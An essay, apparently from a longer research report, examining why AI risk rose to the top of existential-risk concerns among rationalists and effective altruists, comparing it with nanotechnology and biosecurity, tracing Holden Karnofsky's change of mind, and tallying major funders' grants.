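The link between engagement and concern about AI has two obvious explanations. The first is that the arguments persuade people. Most newcomers have thought about poverty and climate change but never about superintelligence. As they get more involved, they read the case for taking AI seriously, and some of them find it convincing. On this reading, the people who have read the most would be the most worried, just as people who have read the most about asbestos are the most worried about it.

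On the second reading, people absorb the opinions of the group they join. They notice which beliefs their friends respect and which lead to jobs and invitations, and they adjust their own, usually without realising it. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion suspected something like this. One asked how many people who believed AI was dangerous had done the maths for themselves. Another guessed very few, and said nobody could, because the answer depended on starting assumptions and there were no data. A third urged the 15 people who had voted down a sceptical post about AI to ask themselves why.

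The 2011 census has some evidence that members absorbed their beliefs. The more attached members were also more likely to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, to be atheists and to judge actions by their consequences. In 2014 the census report described a cluster of people who agreed with Yudkowsky's essays on subjects ranging from physics to MIRI's mission. Many-worlds has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, so a person who accepts both many-worlds and the danger of AI may be trusting Yudkowsky or the group more than weighing each argument. Yudkowsky may also have argued well on both subjects.

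Cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive them, fits this pattern less well. Yudkowsky advocates it, and the more attached members were more likely to have signed up for it or to be considering it. But they gave it a lower chance of working than newer or more casual members did. If they had simply been copying the group's enthusiasm, their estimates should have been higher.

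A survey taken at one time can't distinguish persuasion from absorption, because both predict that more involved people worry more about AI. The same pattern could arise without anyone changing their mind if people who worry less about AI are more likely to leave. Suppose 20 of 100 newcomers already fear AI most. If half of the other 80 lose interest and leave, 20 of the remaining 60 will fear AI most, so the share rises from a fifth to a third. People who fear AI may also become more engaged because the movement has so much work for them to do.

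Departures can't be the whole explanation, because many members changed their minds. In 2019, 42% of respondents said they now put a different cause first from the one they had favoured when they joined. Most of them had started with global poverty, and a little over half had moved towards the long-term future. Of those who chose the long-term future when they had to pick one area, 55% had changed cause since joining. This counts against the version of the recruitment account in which the movement simply collected people already worried about AI. But the answers depend on people's memory of what they used to think, and the survey missed anyone who heard the arguments, rejected them and left the movement.

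To distinguish persuasion from absorption, researchers would have to question people before they joined and follow them for years, including those who left. It would help to know what each person had read and who their friends were at each stage. Changing their minds soon after reading a book, before they knew anybody in the movement, would suggest persuasion. Absorption would be more likely if they changed their minds after making friends there and couldn't say which argument had convinced them.

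The effective altruism surveys are a rough start on such a study. The analysts matched email addresses and logins to track how individual members' politics changed between 2022 and 2024, and they could do the same for views on AI. But about three quarters of the people who stated their politics in 2022 had no matching response in 2024.

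## Did similar people and money back other dangers?

The surveys cover only people who had already joined these communities. Comparing AI with other dangers is another way to test the sociological explanation. If AI rose because its backers came from computing, other dangers with similar backers should have risen too, and those with different backers should have stayed low. Nanotechnology is the closest match to AI. Engineered pathogens are the contrast, because governments and older fortunes provided most of the early money for work on them.

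### Nanotechnology's founders and donors

Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986, the year he published *Engines of Creation*. The book describes "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Drexler's mentor at MIT was Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, and AI has an important part in the book. According to the Foresight Institute's own history, Drexler reasoned that people who could put atoms anywhere would still need to know which arrangements were useful, and he expected machines to do much of that design work.

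Computer scientists were prominent in the institute. Ralph Merkle, one of its directors, worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and J. Storrs Hall later became its president. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes a split at the institute's conference in November 1998. Drexler's supporters included many computer scientists, while most of the chemists, physicists and materials scientists did not believe in his assemblers. Merkle's explanation was that "computer scientists are very comfortable with the idea." They could build an assembler on a computer, whereas a chemist would have to build one out of atoms.

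The donors had similar backgrounds. In 1996 James Von Ehr, who founded the software company Altsys, and Marc Arnold, who ran a wireless telecommunications company, put up a $250,000 prize for the first team to build a working nanometre-scale robotic arm and computing device. Nobody had won it two decades later. Von Ehr also started a company, Zyvex, to build Drexler's assembler. Sun Microsystems, the computer maker, helped pay for a technical roadmap that Foresight published in 2007 with Battelle, a research organisation.

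The circle also included people from other professions. According to the Foresight Institute's newsletter, the committee that awarded the institute's 1993 prize included a chemistry professor, a protein scientist from Du Pont and an engineering professor, as well as Merkle and Drexler. But believers in self-copying assemblers, the version of nanotechnology that frightened Bostrom, tended to come from computing at least as clearly as the people who worried about AI.

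Some of the people were the same. In May 2000, according to Timelines, Yudkowsky "rushed out" a paper on how to design a general AI, in time for a Foresight gathering. The first post on Foresight's new blog was about the paper. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute ten weeks after the paper. Like the early Singularity Institute, Foresight wanted both to bring about a technology and to prevent its misuse. Foresight's donors mostly paid for efforts to bring the technology about.

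### Bill Joy's warning

The most famous warning about nanotechnology came from a programmer. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist, had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix. In April 2000 he published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay in Wired magazine about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Joy (2000) argued that these technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two ways. Robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could all copy themselves. Making them would also require only knowledge, not rare materials or a large factory, so a small group or a single person could cause mass destruction.

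He did not rank AI above the other two. He worried that somebody would release a genetically engineered plague, deliberately or by accident, as a molecular biologist does in a novel he had read almost twenty years before. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that the breakthrough leading to assemblers might come within twenty years.

Joy's story of how he came to these fears fits poorly with the familiarity account. His work had made him less afraid of AI. He had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, and software was so fragile that thinking machines seemed very far away. He began to worry in 1998, after talking with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and then reading Kurzweil's book. Advances in molecular electronics also persuaded him that computers would keep getting faster for another thirty years. His experience made him more fearful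 only after that. A career spent struggling to make software reliable had taught him that engineers overestimate their ability to design things.

Joy's view of nanotechnology depended on what physicists told him. He had loved *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and spoke at Foresight's first conference in 1989. Physicists then convinced him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to other things. In 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical. He went back to the book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its chapter on dangers.

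His remedy was "relinquishment" rather than more programming. He meant giving up research that is too dangerous to pursue, and his model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. He wrote that if he came to believe that more reliable software made the world more dangerous, he would be morally obliged to stop working on it. He was a very successful programmer, and he is an exception to both parts of the potato-farming critic's suspicion, which was that programmers had found a danger that flattered their profession and a remedy that let them keep their jobs.

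### Why nanotechnology fell

Two years after Joy's essay, Bostrom put the misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list. By 2011 it was far behind AI in LessWrong's census. The professions of its backers do little to explain this fall, since computer scientists and technology entrepreneurs supported the worry about nanotechnology both when it topped the list and when it dropped.

Differences in money don't explain the fall well either. GiveWell's June 2015 overview, *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, puts Foresight's 2013 revenue at $814,135. The Singularity Institute took in somewhat more in 2011, the year of the census. These figures are from different years, and nobody outside Foresight knew how much of its budget went to atomically precise manufacturing (Drexler's later name for building with atoms). Still, the two organisations were about the same size when LessWrong's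 members were already four times as likely to name AI. MIRI's revenue was about twice Foresight's in 2013, but opinion had moved before then.

A better explanation is that scientists did not agree that atomically precise manufacturing was possible. The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed Drexler's calculations and found no specific error, but concluded that nobody could yet predict what such machines could do. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive. Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, thought a dangerous form of the technology might be possible within a decade if people invested enough and agreed on how to develop it. The other three scientists GiveWell interviewed expected it to take longer.

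GiveWell's overview also gave donors two reasons to wait. The people interviewed thought a sudden advance was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless somebody developed the technology in secret. Drexler also knew of no technical research agenda for making nanotechnology safer, whereas MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had each published one for AI. A donor who feared the two technologies equally would have found more to fund in AI.

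The decline also had a social cause, unrelated to software fortunes. According to Foresight's history, Drexler's picture of replicators running wild made many scientists unwilling to take his ideas seriously, because they did not want to be blamed for a danger they considered impossible. Drexler later moved from swarms of assemblers to a factory the size of a microwave oven, which would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. He has argued that fear of the dangers helped to push his version of the technology out of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme. The programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion in 2015 and no focused effort to develop atomically precise manufacturing.

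Machine learning was meanwhile advancing quickly. AI and nanotechnology therefore differed in technical progress as well as in their place on the list, which limits what the comparison can prove. A background in computing may explain why these people took both dangers seriously when most chemists laughed at nanotechnology and most of the public had never thought about AI. Technical progress would then explain which of the two they came to fear more. Even the Foresight Institute followed the trend towards AI, and its staff page now lists a manager for an "AI Node" in Berlin.

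### Who paid for protection against pathogens

Biosecurity, the effort to prevent and prepare for natural, accidental or deliberate outbreaks, had a large private funder before it had much government money. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, built on a General Motors fortune, spent $44.1 million on it between 2000 and 2010, more than five times what the Singularity Institute and MIRI took in from 2010 to 2015. The money went to public campaigns on preparing for emergencies, Interpol's training of police worldwide, and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's Center for Biosecurity, which is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Sloan also paid for a National Academies report on how terrorists might misuse biological research.

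US government spending on biodefence rose by more than 2,000% over the same decade, and Sloan claims some of the credit. The anthrax letters of 2001 must also have contributed a great deal, since they killed people and closed government buildings less than two years after the programme started.

Other old money came from the Carnegie Corporation, founded by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie. In a review of its grants, the corporation said that when efforts to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons stalled, it turned to educating researchers about the dangerous uses of their own work and to bringing scientists and policymakers together (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2009). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which the broadcaster Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded in 2001, also worked to reduce the threat of biological weapons.

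There is little sign that these funders weighed pathogens against AI. Sloan's history of its programme doesn't mention AI, and when the programme ended the foundation moved to other biological subjects, such as indoor microbes and synthetic biology. Its programme director, Paula Olsiewski, told Open Philanthropy (2013) that she knew of no estimates of how likely a bioterrorist attack was or how large the risk might be. Sloan had never quantified the risk it worked on, so it was not ranking threats to humanity's future. It was preparing a country for attacks that might kill thousands or millions of people, and it hardly considered what could end civilisation.

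When Carnegie did fund work on AI, it did so through biology. The Brown University Pandemic Center (2026) describes a Carnegie grant for reducing risks from new technologies, including "AI-assisted biotechnology" and mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules). The example suggests that people who work on disease also see a new technology in terms of the field they know, though a pandemic centre could hardly have treated AI in any other way.

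Technology investors also put money into defences against disease early on. In February 2006 Kleiner Perkins, the venture capital firm that had backed Google, Netscape and Sun, raised $200 million for the first venture fund devoted to biodefence and pandemics, according to VentureBeat's *Kleiner Perkins surprises with $200 million pandemic fund* (2006). Joy, by then a partner in the firm, and another partner, John Doerr, had been warning for years that the world was badly prepared for a pandemic, Institutional Investor's *Pandemic fund a natural for Kleiner* noted at the time.

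The fund was about 25 times the Singularity Institute's total revenue from 2010 to 2015. It invested in companies that made vaccines, antiviral drugs and ventilators, including Novavax, which had a candidate vaccine for COVID-19 in 2020. One partner, Beth Seidenberg, travelled to Washington once or twice a month to press for an agency that would develop and buy medicines for emergencies, and Congress created it in 2006. Axios' *The legacy of Kleiner Perkins' 2006 pandemic fund* (2020) attributes the lack of a second fund mainly to the firm's decision to stop raising small specialised funds.

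Kleiner Perkins hoped to profit from these investments, and the immediate worry was bird flu rather than an engineered plague that might kill everyone. So the fund is weak evidence of what technology people considered the greatest existential risk. But it does show that some of the most influential of them saw a serious danger outside computing and put money into reducing it.

Money from technology fortunes later also went to established biosecurity organisations. When the Nuclear Threat Initiative expanded its work on biology, it received $6 million from Open Philanthropy and $250,000 from the Gates Foundation, according to an announcement copied on the Longterm Wiki. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants have since passed $260 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*.

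### What else technology donors gave to

Thiel's gifts show that he preferred ambitious technology to warnings about it. A biography on Cato Unbound, an online magazine, lists his support for a prize for slowing or reversing ageing in mice, for the Singularity Institute, and for the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build independent communities at sea. At the 2010 philanthropy event, he offered to match each guest's donations to eight groups, up to $1,000 per group. Xconomy's reporter counted about 200 guests, so the offer could have cost him at most about $1.6 million. The groups worked on such things as nanotechnology, ageing, space and cheaper genome sequencing, and none of them existed to prevent pandemics.

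There is some evidence for donor selection. Thiel told his guests that he was looking for technologies that would make things dramatically better. Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* repeats a similar argument from the press coverage, that people who made money in technology should put some of it back into technology-oriented nonprofits. A group that trained policemen to recognise anthrax would have had little chance with a donor who thought this way. But such a donor would also have preferred Foresight to an institute that only warned about AI, so this preference does not explain why AI overtook nanotechnology.

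Fear of AI also accounted for little of what technology donors gave as a group. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Calculating Philanthropy of Silicon Valley* reports that America's fifty largest individual donors gave away $15 billion in 2017, with 60% of it, or $9 billion, coming from technology fortunes. MIRI's revenue from all sources that year was $5.9 million, less than a tenth of one percent of the $9 billion. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, had given about half a billion dollars to research on extending life. Other donors were paying for vaccines or planning to cure all diseases.

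In the same article, the writer George Gilder made another version of the critics' charge, calling the technology elite's fear of AI "provincialism and myopia". He thought they exaggerated the importance of their own companies and era. He may be right about some of them, but if they believed their industry was about to decide humanity's fate, they were giving remarkably little money to influence the outcome.

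Jaan Tallinn gave more of his attention to it, and he did not confine himself to AI. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University with the philosopher Huw Price and the astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, describes AI as the centre's main topic. But that description comes from a chronology of ideas about superintelligence, which was bound to emphasise AI, and the centre has also studied biological and environmental dangers. Tallinn, a donor who already feared AI and had raised money for the Singularity Institute, thus helped create a centre where researchers could argue that other dangers were worse.

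### Which explanations survive the comparisons

The four cases look like this.

| Cause | Main backers | Some of the money | Place on the list of existential risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Programmers, philosophers and technology donors | Singularity Institute and MIRI: $8.0 million in revenue, 2010–2015 | Fourth of Bostrom's "bangs" in 2002, first in Ord's estimates in 2020 |
| Nanotechnology | Drexler, computer scientists, software and telecoms entrepreneurs | Foresight: $814,135 in revenue, 2013 | First in 2002, no estimate of its own in 2020 |
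| Engineered pathogens | Governments, Sloan and Carnegie, with some technology money | Sloan: $44.1 million, 2000–2010; Kleiner Perkins: $200 million fund, 2006 | Fifth in 2002, second in 2020 |
| Life extension | Technology donors | Ellison: about $500 million | Never listed, because it is not a danger |

Programmers understand AI better than they understand molecules, but that familiarity cannot by itself explain why AI overtook nanotechnology. Many computer scientists in Foresight's circle had chosen nanotechnology, and Joy's knowledge of software had made him doubt that machines would think. Familiarity better explains why pathogens got less attention than AI, since hardly anyone in the early existential-risk groups had trained in biology. Even there, it may have affected what people worked on more than what they feared. LessWrong's programmers thought an engineered pandemic was more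 likely than AI to kill most of humanity.

Recruitment is a more convincing explanation for AI's lead over pathogens. A biologist who worried about engineered diseases in 2005 could get a job at the Center for Biosecurity or in a government laboratory, and didn't need to call the subject existential risk or join a web forum about it. Someone who worried about superintelligence could go to the Singularity Institute or FHI and almost nowhere else. A community devoted to existential risk would therefore have attracted more people who feared AI, even if just as many people overall feared pathogens. Recruitment explains AI's lead over nanotechnology less well, because people who feared nanotechnology also had few places to go and moved in the same circles. Yudkowsky's essays did recruit people to worry about AI, and nanotechnology had no such recruiter after 2006, but that was because a talented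 writer happened to take up AI, not because of his profession.

The comparison with nanotechnology doesn't support donor selection as an explanation, since technology donors supported both AI and nanotechnology. Donor selection could explain part of the gap between AI and pathogens if Thiel's tastes were typical. The Kleiner Perkins fund suggests that they weren't, or at least that investors seeking profit had different tastes.

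Amplification passes both tests, but easily, because it requires only that money enlarged a conviction people already had. After 2014 the large gifts went to AI, where conviction was growing, rather than to nanotechnology, where it had faded. The much larger sums spent on biodefence did not make pathogens longtermists' top concern, probably because Sloan and the government were paying for public health and security rather than for arguments about extinction.

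All of this rests on a few cases, and anyone choosing them now knows how they turned out. The comparison with pathogens is further complicated because governments were already spending heavily on biodefence. Someone who thought AI and pathogens equally dangerous might reasonably have given to work on AI risk, where an extra $100,000 would pay for a noticeable share of all such work worldwide. That would explain a gap in private donations without any bias towards computing. It would less easily explain why Ord put the risk from AI at three times the risk from engineered pathogens, unless he expected the biodefence spending to work.

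## What turned the largest funder to AI, and what did its money change?

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, which became the largest funder of work on AI risk. He had studied social studies and worked at a hedge fund, so he had no particular reason to think computers posed the world's greatest danger. He recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he first heard about the danger in 2007 from people around the Singularity Institute, including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. He took about eight years to decide that it deserved substantial funding, and he wrote about his doubts during that time.

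He never dismissed the subject. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the discussion. But he didn't think a gift to the Singularity Institute would do much good.

### The doubts of 2011 and 2012

Early in 2011 Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff. They told him it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. By these rough figures, Thiel supplied between 36% and 50% of its income. The staff had no immediate plans for more money, though a project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

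Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could end humanity, but it bothered him that the famous people who ought to understand the arguments ignored them, and that the people he knew who seemed best placed to judge them disagreed. He wanted the institute to do something impressive, such as win a patent, sell an invention or get explicit endorsements. The staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as their two biggest endorsers. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for somebody with a good rebuttal, without finding anyone. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel and still had doubts, but he thought talking to Tallinn might change his mind.

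Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) spoke by phone on 10 May and edited the transcript together. Karnofsky said that designing safety tools so early was like designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. Tallinn granted this but put the chance of dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more. He compared himself to a man with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing is the worst choice. Dario Amodei, who later led safety research at OpenAI and then founded Anthropic, was on the call and was also sceptical. He found the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that they might not apply to anything people built. Tallinn had talked of defusing a bomb, and Amodei warned that the attempt might set it off.

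The argument continued by email. Karnofsky imagined an AI that worked like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn admitted that he hadn't considered one version of this idea, but objected the next day. Somebody could connect such an AI to a simple program that repeatedly queries it for what to send over the internet to achieve some goal, and then sends it. Tallinn argued that the combination would be as dangerous as a machine with goals of its own. Karnofsky thought few reasonable people would be tempted to connect the two.

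A year later, Karnofsky (2012) set out three objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong. The first was that even a "friendly" superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design and found no fault, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because nobody could have tested the theory before the world's fate depended on it.

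In his second objection, he used the example of Google Maps to distinguish tools from agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve a goal, but a tool shows the answer to its user and an agent carries it out. Nearly all software worked as a tool, so he expected that advanced AI could too. He argued that the institute was steering people towards the more dangerous kind of machine by trying to design a safe agent.

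His third objection was that the institute's scenario required a sudden jump to superintelligence. He argued that more ordinary programs might first change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He saw an over 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

Karnofsky wasn't impressed by the institute's rich and famous endorsers either. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation of every kind, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil seemed to trust in transparency and strong institutions. As far as Karnofsky knew, neither had publicly agreed with the institute's specific arguments. He thought donors would help its mission more by withholding their money. But he called reducing extinction risks a promising field for philanthropy, and suggested that people who cared about it set money aside for other groups.

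In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt also accuses Open Philanthropy of deception, arguing that it only appeared to change direction when it made AI safety a priority in 2016. Some of the movement's leaders may well have favoured AI all along, but her argument is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's record. He told the institute's supporters, on their own forum, to stop funding it. Meanwhile, Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook money was going to GiveWell's recommended charities, which worked mainly on global health.

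### What changed his mind

Karnofsky summarized his reasons in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), published alongside the longer account. The most important reason concerned experts. In 2012 he had assumed that such an important subject must have experts, and that if they ignored the Singularity Institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to write down. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reason for dismissing the danger.

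Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it was published and thought it made much the same case as the institute, by then called MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or condemn it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving a machine goals that match human values. Karnofsky didn't find other researchers' criticisms of the book compelling, and none that he saw used his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

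Progress in AI also weakened his second objection. Karnofsky came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it rewards, might make an agent much easier to build than a tool. He had also been counting on programmers being able to see how a program reached its answers, and deep learning, which trains large networks on data, made that very hard. Of all the reasons he gave, this one depended least on other people's opinions.

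He had also misjudged how MIRI's staff reasoned. Many of the institute's supporters had told him that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, an argument he rejected as Pascal's Mugging. Conversations with staff at MIRI and FHI persuaded him that they generally claimed much higher probabilities, of at least 1% or 10%. In one of these conversations, published as Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), he said he was interested in global catastrophes generally and saw no very sharp line between them and existential risks.

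There is a strong case that Karnofsky was persuaded. He had published his objections years earlier and said what sort of evidence would persuade him. He got the endorsement he wanted from a professor of AI, after support from two much richer and more famous men had failed to convince him. He also does not mention Moskovitz or Tuna among his reasons for changing his mind about AI.

But his reasoning has a gap. He concluded that no academic field had the expertise to judge the risks of advanced AI. If he was right, AI researchers' failure to produce a convincing rebuttal was not good evidence of the danger, just as their earlier silence had not been good evidence against it. He relied partly on trust instead. Nobody he knew of had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom or MIRI's staff, and he decided to give more weight in future to arguments that drew serious attention from effective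 altruists. He also wanted Open Philanthropy to pay for the movement's growth. This risked counting the same opinion twice, because he would be treating the community's interest as evidence while funding its expansion.

### Friends, housemates and advisers

Karnofsky expected readers to wonder whether his friends had influenced him. He thought his changing social circle was a relatively minor factor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI before joining Open Philanthropy, and heard more of other people's views through Beckstead. His other housemates sympathised with effective altruism but were not closely involved in it. Otherwise he met the movement's members mainly through work.

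Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed the closest ties when it announced a grant to OpenAI in March of that year. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, lived in Karnofsky's house and were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two companies that best fitted what it was looking for, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". If it consulted Amodei and Christiano on this, it was asking them to help judge their own employer. It also spoke to other AI laboratories and to organisations focused on safety.

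These ties cast more doubt on the choice of OpenAI than on Karnofsky's belief that AI was dangerous, which he held by early 2015, before OpenAI existed. Some of his friends had also influenced him in the opposite direction. In 2011 Amodei shared Karnofsky's doubts about the Singularity Institute. Friends in technical fields who didn't belong to the institute's community often found the idea of a tool AI intuitive, which made Karnofsky more confident in his criticism.

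Still, he learned what AI researchers thought largely from the ones he happened to know, and he was living in San Francisco. If he had moved to Geneva in 2013, he would probably have met more epidemiologists and might have decided sooner that pandemics were neglected. It is less clear that he would have thought AI any safer.

Outsiders can no longer check most of these connections. In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason. Staff must still report their ties internally before anyone approves a grant. According to the policy, refusing every grant that involves a personal connection would mean passing over some of the best opportunities, which is plausible in a field where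 so many people know each other. But without the disclosures, outsiders cannot compare how often friends received money for AI with how often they received it for biosecurity or animal welfare.

### Who gave what, and when

Elon Musk's money came first. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that he gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded. The gift was larger than the total revenue of the Singularity Institute and MIRI from 2010 to 2015.

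Karnofsky thought the gift might be a reason to stay out, because if the arguments that had convinced him had also convinced other people with money, the field might no longer need his. During 2015, Open Philanthropy studied the institute's call for research proposals, decided to help fund it, and hired Daniel Dewey to survey the rest of the field. Karnofsky also came to expect powerful AI sooner than he had before. In 2016 he argued publicly that AI risk was an outstanding cause for philanthropists.

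Some technology donors paid for warnings about AI but were prepared to spend far more on building it. In 2015 Musk joined Thiel, Sam Altman and other backers in promising OpenAI $1 billion, a hundred times his gift to the Future of Life Institute that year. Campos and Schiff also report that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Thiel, who became the company's first investor.

Open Philanthropy spent its first few years choosing causes. Karnofsky said in 2017 that its giving had first reached a high level the year before. Donors gave more than $100 million on its recommendation in 2016, not counting Moskovitz and Tuna's separate gifts to GiveWell's top charities. Open Philanthropy made its large AI grants after that.

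| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | $1,995,425 |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |

OpenAI got eight times as much from Open Philanthropy as MIRI did that year, and fifteen times as much as FHI did in the same month. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered general support instead, and Karnofsky was to join the board and help oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. It also disliked providing too much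 of any organisation's income, and OpenAI had other backers.

Open Philanthropy entered the partnership partly to raise the profile and legitimacy of work on AI risk and to improve career prospects for leading researchers who wanted to work on safety. The grant is unusually direct evidence that a funder already convinced of the danger meant to make concern about it more respectable.

Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* described the grant as the price of a board seat and argued that OpenAI diverted attention and resources from groups really working on superintelligence, such as MIRI and FHI. Campos and Schiff report a related complaint, that the money accelerated AI. They also report the defenders' answer that OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant did little to speed up AI but may have bought some influence over safety.

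The two parts of that answer are hard to reconcile, because if OpenAI could easily have replaced the money, it had little reason to let the donor influence its decisions in return. Open Philanthropy planned a more thorough review at the end of the three years, which might have settled the matter, but people who later looked for a published version couldn't find one.

Open Philanthropy had also chosen biosecurity and farm animal welfare as priorities between 2013 and 2015. Campos and Schiff estimate that its AI grants totaled $330 million by 2023. Its biosecurity grants have now passed $260 million. The biosecurity figure is more recent, so the gap in 2023 was probably wider than these totals suggest, and AI has received more money since. But if Open Philanthropy had divided its money in proportion to Ord's estimates of the risks, AI would have received three times as much as engineered pathogens.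 The totals suggest that it took both dangers seriously and wasn't interested only in software.

### What the money built

The additional funding paid for conferences, fellowships, internships, online courses and independent researchers. It also paid for organisations that trained newcomers, such as MATS, which matched candidates with experienced mentors for six months. Universities had no established courses in AI safety, so funders often had to take a risk on people without the usual credentials. Funders also supported forums where researchers could publish without formal peer review. Campos and Schiff think the importance of Open Philanthropy's money is hard to overstate, because it let the organisation act on its strategic preferences through so many channels.

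In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jazwinska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) examined how the AI safety community decides what counts as knowledge and passes its ideas on. They concentrated on web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions, and found that building the community and producing its research reinforced each other.

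They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who is curious about the ethics of AI. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about the future of humanity, and chooses a career in reducing the risks of AI. She builds language models at a technology company and spends her free time reading safety papers on the same forums. Eventually she notices that the community that shaped her major decisions is also influencing companies, journalists and governments.

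A donor could affect every step of that path without persuading her directly, by paying for the student group, the career advice and the research she reads. If she then persuaded her friends, the gift would have further effects that don't appear in any list of grants. Amplification in this sense works through recruitment as well as publicity.

The imaginary student could still have good reasons for what she believes. Physicists also go to reading groups, compete for prizes and get jobs through their teachers. Ahmed and colleagues chose to study one community in depth, so their work can't show whether AI safety depends more on such influences than climate science or AI ethics does. They also date the community to the early 2000s, before the largest donors arrived. Ahmed has since begun interviewing people for a follow-up study, according to UC Santa Cruz (2025).

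The loss of one major donor offers a rough test of how much the community needed the money. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruism and longtermism through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt, and a court later sent him to prison for fraud. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless found the community "still going strong", so its members' belief in AI risk evidently didn't depend on his money. But Open Philanthropy was still making grants, so we don't know what would have happened if all the large donors had stopped giving.

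The timing of public interest in AI risk also makes it hard to give donors too much credit for it. Discussion of extinction became common in the news soon after the Future Fund's spending, but it also followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Campos and Schiff treat as a turning point in public and political awareness. A grant to a research institute could hardly have had the same effect on people who had never thought about AI. Money probably mattered more in the years before, when it paid to train the people whom journalists and officials later called for advice.

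### A field that talks mostly to itself?

AI safety researchers have mostly worked apart from AI ethics researchers, who study discrimination and other present harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two.

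Those figures overstate the separation. About half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, and the sample contained slightly more papers purely on ethics than purely on safety. Co-authorship also doesn't show who funded the work, since researchers often work with people who share their methods, whoever funds them.

Another worry is that researchers who share funders and friends may not check each other's claims very hard. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, but nine discussed their own limitations in some detail. One person coded all ten papers, and the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28% within the statistical margin. The papers were about technical methods, so we can't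 judge from weak checking among them whether the older argument that AI might end humanity is wrong.

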